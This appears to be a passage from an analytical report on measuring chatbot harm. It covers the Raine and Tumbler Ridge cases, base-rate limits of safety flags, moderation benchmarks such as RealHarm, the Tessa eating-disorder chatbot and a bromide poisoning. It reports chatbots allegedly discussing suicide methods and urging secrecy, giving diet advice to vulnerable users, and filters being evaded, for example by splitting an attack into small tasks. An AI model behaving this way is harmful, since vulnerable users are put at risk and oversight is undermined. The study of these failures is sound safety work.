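Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step procedure for questions like this one. They based it on threat modelling, which computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. They wrote it for open models, but it works for any chatbot once the analyst has chosen what to compare the chatbot with. The table shows the steps applied to Palm Springs, with web search and books as the comparison.

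| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Palm Springs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A man with an extremist motive asks a chatbot about explosions. He allegedly has a partner who supplies chemicals. |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without the model | Instructions were easy to find by 1997, and bombers had used them. |
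| 3. Existing defences | What already protects society | The law bans teaching bomb-making for a crime, and police investigate plots. Neither stopped this attack. |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds, given steps 2 and 3 | Records show that he researched the subject with a chatbot. They don't show that an answer changed the bomb. |
| 5. Ease of new defences | How well society could adapt | Chatbots could refuse, but he could have looked elsewhere. Controls on chemicals would apply whatever his source. |
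| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | The allegations are untested, and the analysis assumes that he could have found equally good instructions. |

The analysis fails at step 4. It gives no good reason to think that the chatbot made the bombing more likely or more destructive, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot didn't. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that the studies they found incomplete were not enough to show added risk, but that the gaps didn't make those studies wrong.

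The framework also helps explain why people disagree about chatbot answers on explosives. Someone who shows that a chatbot will answer a terrorist's question has mostly completed step 1. Someone who replies that the answer is on the internet has completed part of step 2. Both may be right, but neither has shown what the model adds. A developer who claims that its model's answer did no harm needs evidence at step 4 as much as a critic does.

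The result depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before, starting from web search. Every developer could say its release added little, yet the fifth model would raise that chance by five points over web search. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different comparisons, and an analyst should compare a new model with at least the best existing model and the situation before chatbots.

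They also acknowledge that the framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Information about explosives has real benefits, since miners, road builders and farmers have legitimate questions. The framework also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Evidence that would settle the question

To judge how much a chatbot helped with a single attack, investigators would need the complete conversations, including the answers, and a record of the attacker's other searches. If the device followed a detail that appeared only in the chatbot's answer, that would show that the attacker used the answer, much as the Topeka suspect's admission showed that he had used the magazine. But he might have built the device without it. The answer probably added little if he had already downloaded a manual with the same detail, but it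 probably added a lot if he had searched for days and succeeded only after asking the chatbot.

Experiments could measure the average difference a chatbot makes without anyone building a weapon. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless technical task that requires similar searching and problem-solving, as the biology laboratory trial did with a harmless virus. One group would have only the web, a second would also have a helpful chatbot, and a third would have the web and a chatbot that refused the crucial questions. Comparing the last two groups would show how much refusals reduce success when people can look elsewhere. It would not show how real attackers behave, because volunteers don't share their motives or fear of arrest.

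Crime statistics would include real attackers, but such cases are rare. Investigators linked 34 cases to internet literature between 1985 and June 1996, or about three a year. If cases occur independently at that rate, researchers would need roughly 140 years of records before a change and another 140 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. Detecting a doubling would take about eight years of records on each side, and other things would also have changed in that time.

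Developers could check their own records for how often users rephrased a question after a chatbot refused to answer it, and how often they dropped the subject. This would help estimate f, although someone who stops asking one chatbot may have moved to another. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that when a chatbot refused, they switched accounts and asked outside trainers for help. A developer looking only at the abandoned accounts would have counted them as having given up.

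## Flagged conversations before a suicide and a mass shooting

OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations with two users months before their recent deaths. One was a teenager who died by suicide, and the other killed eight people and then herself. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed argue that the flags were warnings the company failed to act on. To judge how well such flags predict harm, we would also need to know how many users with similar flags neither came to harm nor hurt anyone.

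### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence, including 23 above 90%. A score of 90% means the classifier rates a message as very likely to contain self-harm content, not that the writer has a 90% chance of coming to harm.

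The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint calls this escalation unmistakable. But it also alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the system may have flagged about the same share of his messages throughout. The rise in flags could still have been a warning, because such heavy use was itself a change in his behaviour. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning.

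The last image he uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm. The chatbot's reply, as quoted in the complaint, referred openly to his suicidal plans. The chatbot could draw on the rest of the conversation when it replied, but the score was apparently based on the image alone.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. If he told ChatGPT about those earlier thoughts, his messages contained even more evidence that he was in danger, whether or not the replies increased that danger.

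The case is pending, so these are the two sides' accounts and not findings. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar suits in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) says a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would bring stricter liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

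### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Authorities say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the scenarios as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

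O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were present at the shooting sued in September, after the families of seven victims had sued in April. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part in the decision. The Journal's report supports the claim that some staff wanted to call the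 police, but it does not mention a public relations motive.

The attacker got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. The police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew, or it might have led them to do more.

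In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun changing its rules for contacting the police several months before. Under the new rules, a conversation may count as an imminent risk even if the user doesn't mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural specialists help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

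DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

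### Ratings of users and ratings of replies

A score for a user's message and a score for a chatbot's reply measure different things, even if the same classifier produces both. A reply can cause harm, so its score should predict the reply's effect. Someone who writes about suicide may be in danger whatever the chatbot replies, so a user's message can predict a death without causing it. The four-factor formula therefore applies to the reply but not to the message.

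In the Tumbler Ridge case, the system flagged what the user wrote. The plaintiffs make a separate claim about ChatGPT's replies. They allege that OpenAI supplied, in the words of Michigan Public (2026), "a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT". The reported flag is not evidence for or against that claim.

The Raine case is less clear because the complaint doesn't specify who wrote the 377 flagged messages. It presents the scores as a record of Adam's crisis, which suggests that he wrote them. But it also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, so the 377 may include some of ChatGPT's replies. The total is evidence that Adam was in danger if he wrote all the flagged messages, but it is partly evidence about the product if ChatGPT wrote many of them. The evidence about the product would be ambiguous, because a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also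 mentions suicide.

The complaint also cites ratings of the chatbot's replies, taken from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a perfect score on a test of self-harm instructions that used single prompts, but scored 73.5% on one that used conversations with several turns. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a long conversation is much closer to how Adam used the chatbot. A good score on single prompts would have been a poor guide to what he might be told after months of talking.

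### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 will come to serious harm. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Will come to harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people for whom the feared outcome does occur. Here it is 9/10,009, or about 0.09%, so roughly 1,111 people get a false alarm for every person the classifier correctly identifies. In general:

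PPV = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

- s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches (0.9).
- b is the base rate, or how common the outcome is among all users (0.00001).
- f is the share of other users that it wrongly flags (0.01).

The PPV is so small because the base rate is low. Catching the tenth person would raise it only from 0.09% to 0.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from 10,000 to 9.

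Overall accuracy hides this problem. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the Raine complaint, the company's moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure measures how well the tool identifies what a text is about, not whether its writer will come to harm. Even an accuracy figure for predicting harm would mean little. In the example, the classifier is correct for 99% of users, while a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.999%.

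The classifier in the example is still very informative, because a flagged user is about 890 times as likely to come to harm as an unflagged one. If a company could help only 10,009 people, it should choose the flagged ones. The flag is therefore excellent for deciding whom to look at first, although it is a very poor basis for concluding that a particular person is about to die.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1,500 people per million users, or about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time.

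The World Health Organization's estimates imply about 9 suicides a year for every 100,000 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million users die by suicide at that rate, roughly 1,400 of them do so each week. Even if all 1,400 had shown explicit signs in their chats that week, they would make up about 0.12% of the users who showed such signs.

The share who die by suicide could be higher over a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, it could reach 6% within a year. If different people showed them each week, the maximum would stay near 0.12%. The real share must be below the maximum, because many people who die by suicide never mention it to a chatbot.

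Most of these conversations would count as false alarms only because the outcome being predicted is death. A person who planned suicide and survived was still in serious trouble. A flag used to offer help only needs to identify someone who is suffering, and most of the flags may do that correctly.

Mass shootings are even harder to predict. Suppose that 10 of 800 million users will carry out a mass shooting in the next year, and that a system catches all 10 and wrongly flags only one user in 100,000. That false alarm rate is a thousand times lower than in the first example, but the system would still wrongly flag 8,000 users, and its PPV would be about 0.12%. Most people wrongly flagged for violence also need help less than those wrongly flagged for suicide, since many of them are writing fiction or asking about the news.

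### What clinical prediction has achieved

Doctors have tried to predict suicide with much better information than a chat log, including diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier attempts. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 prediction models, covering more than 14 million people. Most models classified patients well overall. But in most models that predicted deaths by suicide, 1% or less of the people flagged as high risk died that way (the PPV).

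Newer methods have not solved the problem. Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of machine learning models in *PLOS Medicine*. About 6% of the patients the models classified as high risk later died by suicide. Among people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm, the models had classified more than half as low risk.

Much of the difference between a PPV of 6% and one of 0.09% may come from who the patients were. Many of these studies followed people who had already sought psychiatric care or harmed themselves, and suicide is much more common among them than among the general public. If the classifier in the example screened a group in which one person in 1,000 will come to harm, instead of one in 100,000, its PPV would rise to 8.3% even though the classifier would be no better.

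Chatbot messages might have advantages over medical records. People write to a chatbot daily, sometimes at the moment of crisis, while a record may be months old. Some also tell a chatbot what they have never told a doctor. Whether these advantages improve prediction is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to link chat logs to later deaths, which would be difficult without seriously intruding on privacy.

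### Cases chosen by their endings

We know about Adam Raine's flags because he died. If the complaint's figures are right, he had many flagged messages, but only OpenAI could count how many people with as many are still alive. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had as many as he did in April 2025, there would be 12,000 such people in a single week.

Flags can also seem less predictive than they are if a response prevents the harm, as with the flagged vaccine stories. If a chatbot persuades a flagged user to call a friend and the crisis passes, there is no lawsuit, and a later study would count the flag as a false alarm.

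In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning was also stronger than an automated flag. The system had flagged the account, human reviewers had examined it, and about a dozen employees had then debated whether to call the police. How well such a warning predicts violence depends on how often staff have these debates. If OpenAI's staff had 1,000 a year and one of the users discussed went on to kill someone, the PPV would be 0.1%. If they had only 10, the PPV would be 10%, and calling the police would be much easier to defend.

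O'Leary's letter doesn't include this number. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would re-examine previously flagged cases under its new rules. That could help to supply the number, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm the plan.

OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same account today also doesn't show that its new rules predict violence better. The company knew how the case had ended when it said this, and any loose enough rule would include that account. A fair test would count how many other accounts OpenAI refers to the police under the new rules and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous.

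### Matching the response to the signal

A weak predictor can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap and does little harm to people who didn't need it. As a rule of thumb, a response is justified when

PPV × e × L > c

- e is the share of cases in which the response prevents the harm.
- L is the size of that harm.
- c is the average cost of the response for each person who receives it, including distress and loss of privacy.

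The table applies this to the 10,009 flagged users, on the assumption that an offer of help prevents 1% of the harms and a police visit prevents 30%. In the last row, human reviewers first dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but also one of the nine real cases.

| Response | People who receive it | Real cases among them | People contacted per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of help to everyone flagged | 10,009 | 9 | about 111,000 |
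| Police visit to everyone flagged | 10,009 | 9 | about 3,700 |
| Police visit after human review | 108 | 8 | 45 |

Showing 111,000 people a helpline number is well worth doing if it saves one life. Sending the police to 3,700 homes is harder to justify, because each visit takes time and frightens people, and some visits go badly wrong. If those 3,700 visits prevented one death but caused another, the policy would save no lives on balance.

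The last row gives the best reason not to dismiss flags for their low PPV. Careful review raises the PPV to 7.4%, and 45 visits for each life saved may well be justified. But 99% is optimistic, since the reviewers would work from much the same text as the classifier and may be misled by the same things. They would also have to read 10,009 people's private conversations, which is a drawback in itself.

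Research on clinical prediction supports the case for inexpensive responses. In 2021 Ross and colleagues calculated how accurate a suicide prediction model would have to be to justify its cost in American primary care if high-risk patients received follow-up contact or therapy. They concluded that several existing models were accurate enough, even though most of the patients those models identified would not have died by suicide.

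OpenAI's published procedure has a similar structure. Automated systems flag conversations, staff review them, and OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases in more depth before deciding whether to notify the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a message if the company detects signs of acute distress. The design is sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are in the right places without knowing how many people reach each stage.

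Bans are harder to place in this scheme. They are easy for the company to impose and stop one account from getting further help with violence. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account, and OpenAI no longer connected what she wrote with the earlier warning. A ban may therefore make a dangerous person harder to track without making anyone safer.

A mild response, such as suggesting that the user seek help, can also fail when it is repeated. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, another suggestion was unlikely to work. Persistent flags are a reason to try something stronger, such as having a person read the conversation or sending a message to a parent. The complaint alleges that the company's systems never stopped any of his conversations, despite the flags.

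The police can sometimes make better use of a weak signal than the company can. OpenAI could see what the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote, while the police knew about the guns and the earlier visits to her home. Violence is presumably more common among people with that history than among all ChatGPT users, so the same flag would have a higher PPV for them. This supports letting the police check a name against their own records before they decide whether to visit. It provides less support for sending them every flagged name, because they would hold files on thousands of harmless people.

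Legal writers disagree about whether companies should be required to report threats. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law requiring them to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. It acknowledges that the law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where an imminent threat is not necessarily clear. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) instead favours making companies' practices more transparent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that mandatory reporting would involve large-scale surveillance of private conversations and rely entirely on a last resort instead of on the design of the chatbot.

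The base-rate arithmetic supports that emphasis on design. A company can make its chatbot's replies safer without knowing which user is in danger, whereas it has to single somebody out to call the police. The 10,000 people whom the classifier wrongly flagged would lose little from a more careful reply. Changing the replies for everyone would also reach the tenth person, whom the classifier missed.

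## Chatbot failures that content filters did not flag

There were flags in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, but in many other chatbot failures a content filter would have flagged nothing. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They reviewed more than 700 reports from news sites, social media and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports. They kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot in public use had misbehaved and most of the exchange was public.

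They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the user's messages stayed the same but the chatbot behaved properly. A good filter should flag the originals and pass the corrected versions. They tested ten moderation systems and, for comparison, used three general-purpose language models as judges. The table shows a selection.

| System | Originals flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
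|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61 | 5 |

The first three, all commercial services, caught between 10% and 49% of the failures. Lakera caught more, but it flagged the corrected versions almost as often, so its flags did little to distinguish failures from acceptable replies. These detection rates are slightly too high because of how the team counted flags for filters that read one message at a time. It counted an original as caught if the filter flagged anything in it, including the user's words, but in the corrected versions it checked only the chatbot's words. Flagging an offensive question therefore counted as catching the chatbot's failure in the original, but not as a false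 alarm in the corrected version.

The judge models did much better, but they had several advantages. They were given the whole conversation at once, along with a list of nine hazards that the team had derived from these same incidents. GPT-4o had drafted the corrected versions, so a judge might have distinguished them from the originals partly by style. The models' training data may also have included accounts of famous cases, such as Microsoft's Tay, which, when asked whether the Holocaust happened, replied "it was made up". Le Jeune and colleagues warn that 68 examples are too few for a quantitative benchmark. Still, the gap between 8 and 61 catches on the same conversations is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

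The collection consists of known failures and their corrections, so it can't show how useful a flag would be in practice. If one conversation in 10,000 failed like this and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed as it did in the test, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each failure it caught. The real number might be lower, since ordinary conversations are less provocative than the corrected ones.

### Harm to the company

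In *RealHarm*, "harm" means harm to the deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public. Damage to its reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases, legal liability in 11% and financial loss in 2%. The severity scale also measures effects on the deployer's business. An incident is rated high if it leads to bad coverage in major international media, a large fall in the share price or the forced withdrawal of the chatbot. It is rated low if users complain and the company doesn't respond.

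The same text can get a high or low severity grade depending on who noticed it. A factual error by Google's Bard in a promotional video contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The error can count as one of the most serious cases even if it injured nobody.

Many of the misses were also not failures to spot danger. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, 12% of the hazards were "interaction disconnects", such as a chatbot ending the conversation while the user still has questions. A filter for hate and violence should ignore those. False information made up a third of the hazards, and most filters cannot check facts. Only 5% involved bad guidance to a vulnerable person. The study provides good evidence that filters miss most of the incidents that embarrass companies, but much less evidence about how often they miss harm to people.

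### Newer filters

Nobody appears to have published a test of newer filters on the *RealHarm* conversations. The nearest substitute is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best systems detected 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms, and specialised filters did as well as the best general-purpose models.

The measured improvement is large, but the test was easier in ways that matter here. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content and kept only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A language model wrote all the harmful replies, and a second model paraphrased them, which removed some of the original hedging. The team didn't check whether the replies were factually correct, because it considers that outside a filter's job. A filter could score high on such data and still miss most cases of bland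 or false advice.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers on an internal set, on its own moderation data from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot. On the internal test of accuracy across several policies, the larger classifier scored 46.3% and the general-purpose gpt-oss model of the same size scored 32.5%. ToxicChat's real queries are closer to *RealHarm* than invented queries would be, but the labels still describe only the text, not what followed from it. Results from a retest on *RealHarm* itself would now be hard to interpret, because its conversations have been public since April 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

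### Tessa's diet advice

Le Jeune and colleagues' list of incidents severe for the deployer includes one involving Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to people worried about eating disorders. In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, a consultant named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating fewer calories than she burned. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes Maxwell as saying this "might sound benign to the general listener". But she explained that focusing on weight loss fuels the illness in someone with an eating disorder.

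A content filter would have had no reason to flag this advice, because a doctor might give it to an overweight patient. The advice was dangerous because of its audience, and NEDA knew who that audience was. According to Gizmodo, Maxwell also said that Tessa kept giving such advice after she had told it about her eating disorder.

NEDA disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and acknowledged that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful" (Fortune, 2023). Maxwell told her followers that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her own eating disorder years before, which is a reason to expect harm from its advice. But she was testing the chatbot, and nobody has documented a user whose illness it made worse.

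The technical cause is also disputed. The clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped design Tessa, had approved only prewritten replies. KSHB reported that after reading Maxwell's conversation, she thought the diet advice was AI-generated. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said it had added generative AI in an upgrade covered by NEDA's contract, but NEDA said it had never been told. Tessa had drawn an earlier complaint in October 2022 for recommending fruit instead of "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said those words were prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them.

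*Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the original version of Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women in a trial. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who told that version that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. The programme could evidently help people on average while giving some poor replies. No comparable trial exists for the version that gave diet advice.

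The advice was easy to find elsewhere, and Maxwell said it resembled what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was ten. But people who contact an eating disorders charity are not looking for a diet plan, and a trained helpline worker would have been very unlikely to offer one. The added harm (d in the four-factor formula) is close to zero if the chatbot is compared with a magazine, but could be large if it is compared with the helpline.

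### What is known about the bromide case

Screenshots preserve the Tessa chatbot's text, but there is no documented injury. Doctors documented the injury of a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, but they never saw the text he got from a chatbot.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* presents strong medical evidence that bromide caused the man's illness. He had no psychiatric history, his bromide level was extremely high, and his psychosis faded as his blood chemistry returned to normal. Two weeks after leaving hospital, he was stable without antipsychotic medication. His extremely restrictive diet had also left him short of vitamins C and B12 and folate, which may have contributed to some symptoms, but bromide explains the illness as a whole much better.

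The evidence that ChatGPT played a part is the patient's own account. He first told the hospital that he took no supplements, and he described the experiment only as his condition improved. The doctors inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they tested version 3.5 themselves, they got a reply that suggested bromide but included no question about why they wanted to know.

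If the man had mentioned food, a reply that suggested bromide was a gross error, and a competent judge who read the conversation should have caught it. If he hadn't, the reply may have been an accurate statement about chemistry that he misapplied. He said he had found only literature about eating less sodium, not less chloride. This is weak evidence that ordinary searching would not have led him to bromide, and so that the chatbot made a difference.

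| | Tessa | Bromide case |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot wrote | Documented in screenshots | Inferred from the man's account and the doctors' test |
| Injury to a reader | None documented | Documented by blood tests and a three-week admission |
| Whether the text led to injury | Inferred from clinical knowledge of eating disorders | Inferred from the man's account |

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI answered questions about the case in August 2025 by citing its terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such terms do little to protect a reader who has never seen them, though they may matter in court.

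### One answer, several readers

The Tessa case suggests that a rater needs to know who is reading. Few benchmarks take the reader into account. Yu and colleagues found that only 5 of their 210 benchmarks covered well-documented problems that safety tests usually overlook, such as greater harm to vulnerable people. *Safe for Whom?* tests how much a rating changes when the rater knows who the reader is.

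The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a person whose profile was given to o3 but not to the chatbots.

The judge scored each answer from 1 to 7 on the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of its safeguards. It then combined these into an overall safety score, on which 7 is exceptionally safe, 5 is safe, 3 is somewhat unsafe and 1 is highly dangerous. For example, if likelihood and severity both reached 5, the overall score was supposed to be 1 or 2. The table gives the average overall scores for health advice.

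| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The answers in each row are the same, but the score is about two points lower for highly vulnerable people. Scores for financial advice fell by a similar amount. One imaginary user was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia and asked how to lose weight without a gym. The answer included advice to weigh herself regularly and eat a little less, much like the advice Tessa had given Maxwell. Disordered eating came up only in a line at the end.

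Part of the two-point fall may come from the instructions. The version with profiles let the judge subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. The researchers also didn't check o3's scores against human experts' scores. They consider the direction of the effect more reliable than its size, which seems right.

The study compares ratings only with other ratings. The people were imaginary, so none of them followed the advice or came to harm. One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain the informed ratings can be. A man with credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The researchers argue that the answer would cost him money because it tells him to put the inheritance in a savings account. But that first step was only meant to give him time to think, and the next step was to pay off expensive debt. Whether the advice would hurt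 him depends on whether he read past the first step, and his profile doesn't show that.

### Would more context fix the ratings?

A defender of severity ratings can reply that all these failures come from weak raters, and that filters limited to single messages should be given the whole conversation, the purpose of the service and some facts about the user. This reply is convincing for Tessa, because NEDA could have written one rule against weight-loss advice and any modern judge model could have applied it. The results from *RealHarm* also support the reply, even after some allowance for the judges' advantages.

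General-purpose chatbots are harder to fix because they often lack facts about the user. In a second experiment, *Safe for Whom?* added up to five of these facts, such as age, health or income, to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference. People said they would probably disclose mostly the same facts that professionals considered relevant, so teaching users what to mention may not help much.

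Judge models don't always use context when they have it, either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them and found that they could learn from new information, but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. For example, a judge that treats moderate dieting as healthy might keep approving it for a patient with anorexia.

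Another problem, which even a perfect judge would not solve, is that the same answer can affect readers differently. Suppose that 2 of every 100 people who ask a particular diet question are highly vulnerable, and that the answer should be rated 3 for them and 5 for everyone else. The average is 4.96, so a rater who ignores the reader and gives it a 5 is very close to the average effect but badly wrong about the two people most likely to be hurt. To protect them, the developer would have to identify them or give all 100 people a more cautious answer.

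Sometimes the missing context is in other requests, as when an attacker splits a cyberattack into many small tasks that each look routine. A judge that could see all the tasks would be much more likely to detect the attack, unless the attacker spread them across several accounts or chatbots.

Even a rating that fully accounts for the reader doesn't measure how many people the text reaches, and researchers would still have to compare the rating with outcomes to learn whether it predicts harm.

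### What incident databases can show

Incident databases are an obvious source of data on outcomes. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. These grades describe the reported harm, not the chatbot's text. The tracker would presumably grade the chlorine recipe from the supermarket's meal planner as negligible for physical injury because nobody was hurt, although a content rater would call the recipe dangerous.

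A test of severity ratings needs graded outcomes, but most failures never reach an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters: someone has to recognise that AI was involved, someone has to report the harm, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. As an invented example, suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the four filters and a quiet one has a 50% chance. Then 66% of dramatic failures would enter the database, but only 6% of quiet ones. Dramatic failures would outnumber quiet ones in the database by about ten to one even if both were equally common.

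This could make severity ratings look more predictive of harm than they are. The framework gives a chatbot's shocking output that goes viral as an example of an incident likely to be included. If texts enter the database because they are shocking, texts rated as severe will be common among incidents, whether or not they hurt more people. Bland advice is included mainly when the injury is dramatic. If the man with bromide poisoning had suffered only from tiredness and acne, probably nobody would have reported his case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, are probably undercounted for similar reasons.

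Databases also don't record how many conversations there were in which the same thing could have happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so the count doesn't show that ChatGPT's replies are more dangerous than a smaller rival's. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that people seldom report cases where safeguards worked.

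For some systems, researchers can find a substitute denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses miles driven as the denominator for autonomous cars in California and estimates the use of deepfake software from how many people have bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. For diet advice, the equivalent would be the number of conversations about diet, which only the chatbots' operators can count.

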